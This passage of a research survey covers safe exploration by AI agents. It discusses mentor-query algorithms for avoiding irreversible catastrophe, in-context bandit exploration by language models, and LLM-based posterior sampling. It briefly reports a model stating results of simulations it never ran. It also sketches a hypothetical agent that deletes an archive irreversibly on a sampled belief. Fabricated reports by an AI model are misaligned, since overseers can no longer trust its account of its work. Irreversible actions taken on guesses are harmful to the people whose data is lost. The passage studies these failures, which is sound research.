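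Most theory avoids the problem of irrecoverable mistakes by assumption. If episodes reset, a mistake affects at most one episode. If the agent can always get back to every state, it can recover. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with the best policy only from the states the agent has already reached. An agent stuck in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

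The remaining options are prior knowledge, such as a safe baseline, and outside help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they could not leave unaided, such as when they had pushed an object off a table. If a robot entered such a state anyway, it asked for help. The method reduced human intervention, but it works only where a person can undo the damage.

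### Asking before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers mistakes that nobody can undo. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes this payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for all $T$ steps.

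Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Total regret, not just average regret, must approach zero as $T$ grows, and so must the share of steps at which the agent asks for help.

In general, this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, even though the mentor's actions carry no risk.

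The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated on particular values, the following algorithm works.

The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It picks one, favoring those that have matched the mentor's answers, and looks up the action this policy would take. It then checks the inputs for which the mentor has already demonstrated that action. If none is close enough to the current input, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. It also asks at random occasionally, to update the weights.

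Acting on a nearby answer is reasonable under an assumption called local generalisation:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. If the mentor's action was safe for a similar input $x'$, it is nearly as safe for $x$. With $n$ numbers describing each input and the other quantities fixed, the bounds are

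$$\text{regret} = \tilde{O}\left(T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\right), \qquad \text{questions} = \tilde{O}\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\right)$$

The number of mistakes can grow like $T^{1/(2n+1)}$. But the agent makes them only near familiar inputs, where each adds a risk of at most about $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, so the total risk shrinks as $T$ grows.

### Irreversible dynamics without resets

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 extension also covers reward, in an environment with infinitely many states, possibly irreversible transitions and no resets. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

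Plaut and colleagues prove that the earlier kind of algorithm also works here unmodified. If an algorithm's regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most $R$, with risks added instead of multiplied, its reward regret over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$. Roughly, the agent has a small chance of ever taking a step that sends it somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone, and even then it loses at most one unit of reward per step. Because $R$ approaches zero, the average loss per step does too. Local generalisation now has to hold for the transition probabilities.

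The table shows both sets of bounds for a million steps, with constants and logarithms set to one.

| Numbers describing an input | Steps with a question, 2024 | Bound on added risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Steps with a question, 2025 | Bound on average reward lost per step, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |

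Language models typically represent text by thousands of numbers, so the bounds allow the office agent to ask at almost every step and still provide almost no protection. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that the bounds are weak in high dimensions. They expect an initial dataset to help, since their agent starts with no knowledge.

Local generalisation is the harder assumption for text. "Send the contract to Anna Berg" and "Send the contract to Anna Bergman" look almost identical, but one may send the contract to a competitor. The theorem requires only that some representation places such cases far apart and that the agent can measure distances in it, but this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. The agent must also observe the full state, so this theorem doesn't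 apply to the colleague's unseen edit either.

A company could let its agent edit copies freely and have it ask only before irreversible steps, such as sending a message. The agent would then ask far fewer questions, but somebody would have to decide correctly which steps are irreversible.

### Exploring inside the prompt

An office agent may need to learn after deployment, for example which of two suppliers replies faster. Exploration bonuses are applied during training, but a deployed model usually has fixed weights and can learn only from the text in its prompt.

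*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems. In the main problem, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a table of each button's average reward, which ordinary code had prepared. The same combination without the table did not explore well.

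Newer models do better on the same kind of problem, as long as the options have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the successful prompt to three options with fixed rewards. They named the options with random strings or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were either accurate or reversed. Scores in the table range from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15.

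| Model | Random names | Accurate names | Reversed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

In a clothing recommendation task, OLMo with reversed names chose the worst option every time. In an office, a similar agent could keep relying on a folder called "final" long after everyone else has moved to another one. A regret bound for UCB1 doesn't apply to an agent whose choices depend on such names.

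Other 2026 studies also find that agents built on language models explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better to delegate to. They usually settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that a higher sampling temperature mostly changes how the behaviour looks and leaves the strategy the same. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), state-of-the-art models often did significantly worse than simple heuristics on three interactive tasks. Periodically summarising the history and splitting the available steps among several parallel runs both helped.

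Reasoning seems to help models interpret evidence more than it helps them decide what evidence to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately with a game in which players test four buttons and then name the one that most often shows red. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choice of tests by only 3.0. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model chose its tests less well than people did. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) also found reasoning models most promising for using what is already known, although they were often too slow or expensive.

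### Posterior sampling by language models

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) let an established algorithm, posterior sampling, decide how to explore. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random from this distribution, acts as if it were the real one, and then updates the distribution. For example, if an agent assigns a 70% chance that Anna approves invoices and a 30% chance that Ben does, then in 30% of episodes it acts as if Ben approves them, until the replies show who does.

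Arumugam and Griffiths use a separate language-model call for each of three steps. The first call proposes a plausible environment based on a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know. The second picks the best actions for that environment, and the third revises the summary after the episode. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

On the five-button problem, the method matched or beat ordinary posterior sampling over 100 rounds, but only when the sampling call ran at a high temperature. At lower temperatures, it mostly proposed whatever had worked best so far. The method also found three-digit lock codes and Wordle words with fewer failures than earlier language-model agents.

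The failures correspond to assumptions in the original theory that didn't hold. In a customer service task, GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible faults, and sometimes the real fault wasn't on it. Posterior sampling can't recover from this. When the researchers made sure the real fault was listed, the agent did far better than the alternatives. On a three-state version of RiverSwim, GPT-4o couldn't keep the written summary accurate, while o1-mini matched the tabular algorithm. On a larger river, planning failed again. The regret bound doesn't apply to these agents because the summary only imitates a probability distribution.

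More recently, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the updating step by giving models the initial probabilities and the exact rules linking hypotheses to evidence, then comparing their updates with the correct ones. The models were far off when they answered without reasoning, but reasoning brought them close to the exact answer on simple problems. On problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run, but it came close to the correct answer once it could execute code. An office agent would have to work out the initial probabilities and the rules itself.

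Better updating would not make posterior sampling safe, because the algorithm samples an environment from its beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. Suppose an agent assigns a 1% probability to an environment in which an old archive is worthless and deleting it frees useful space. In about one episode in 100, the agent will sample that environment and delete the archive, and only then learn whether anybody needed it.
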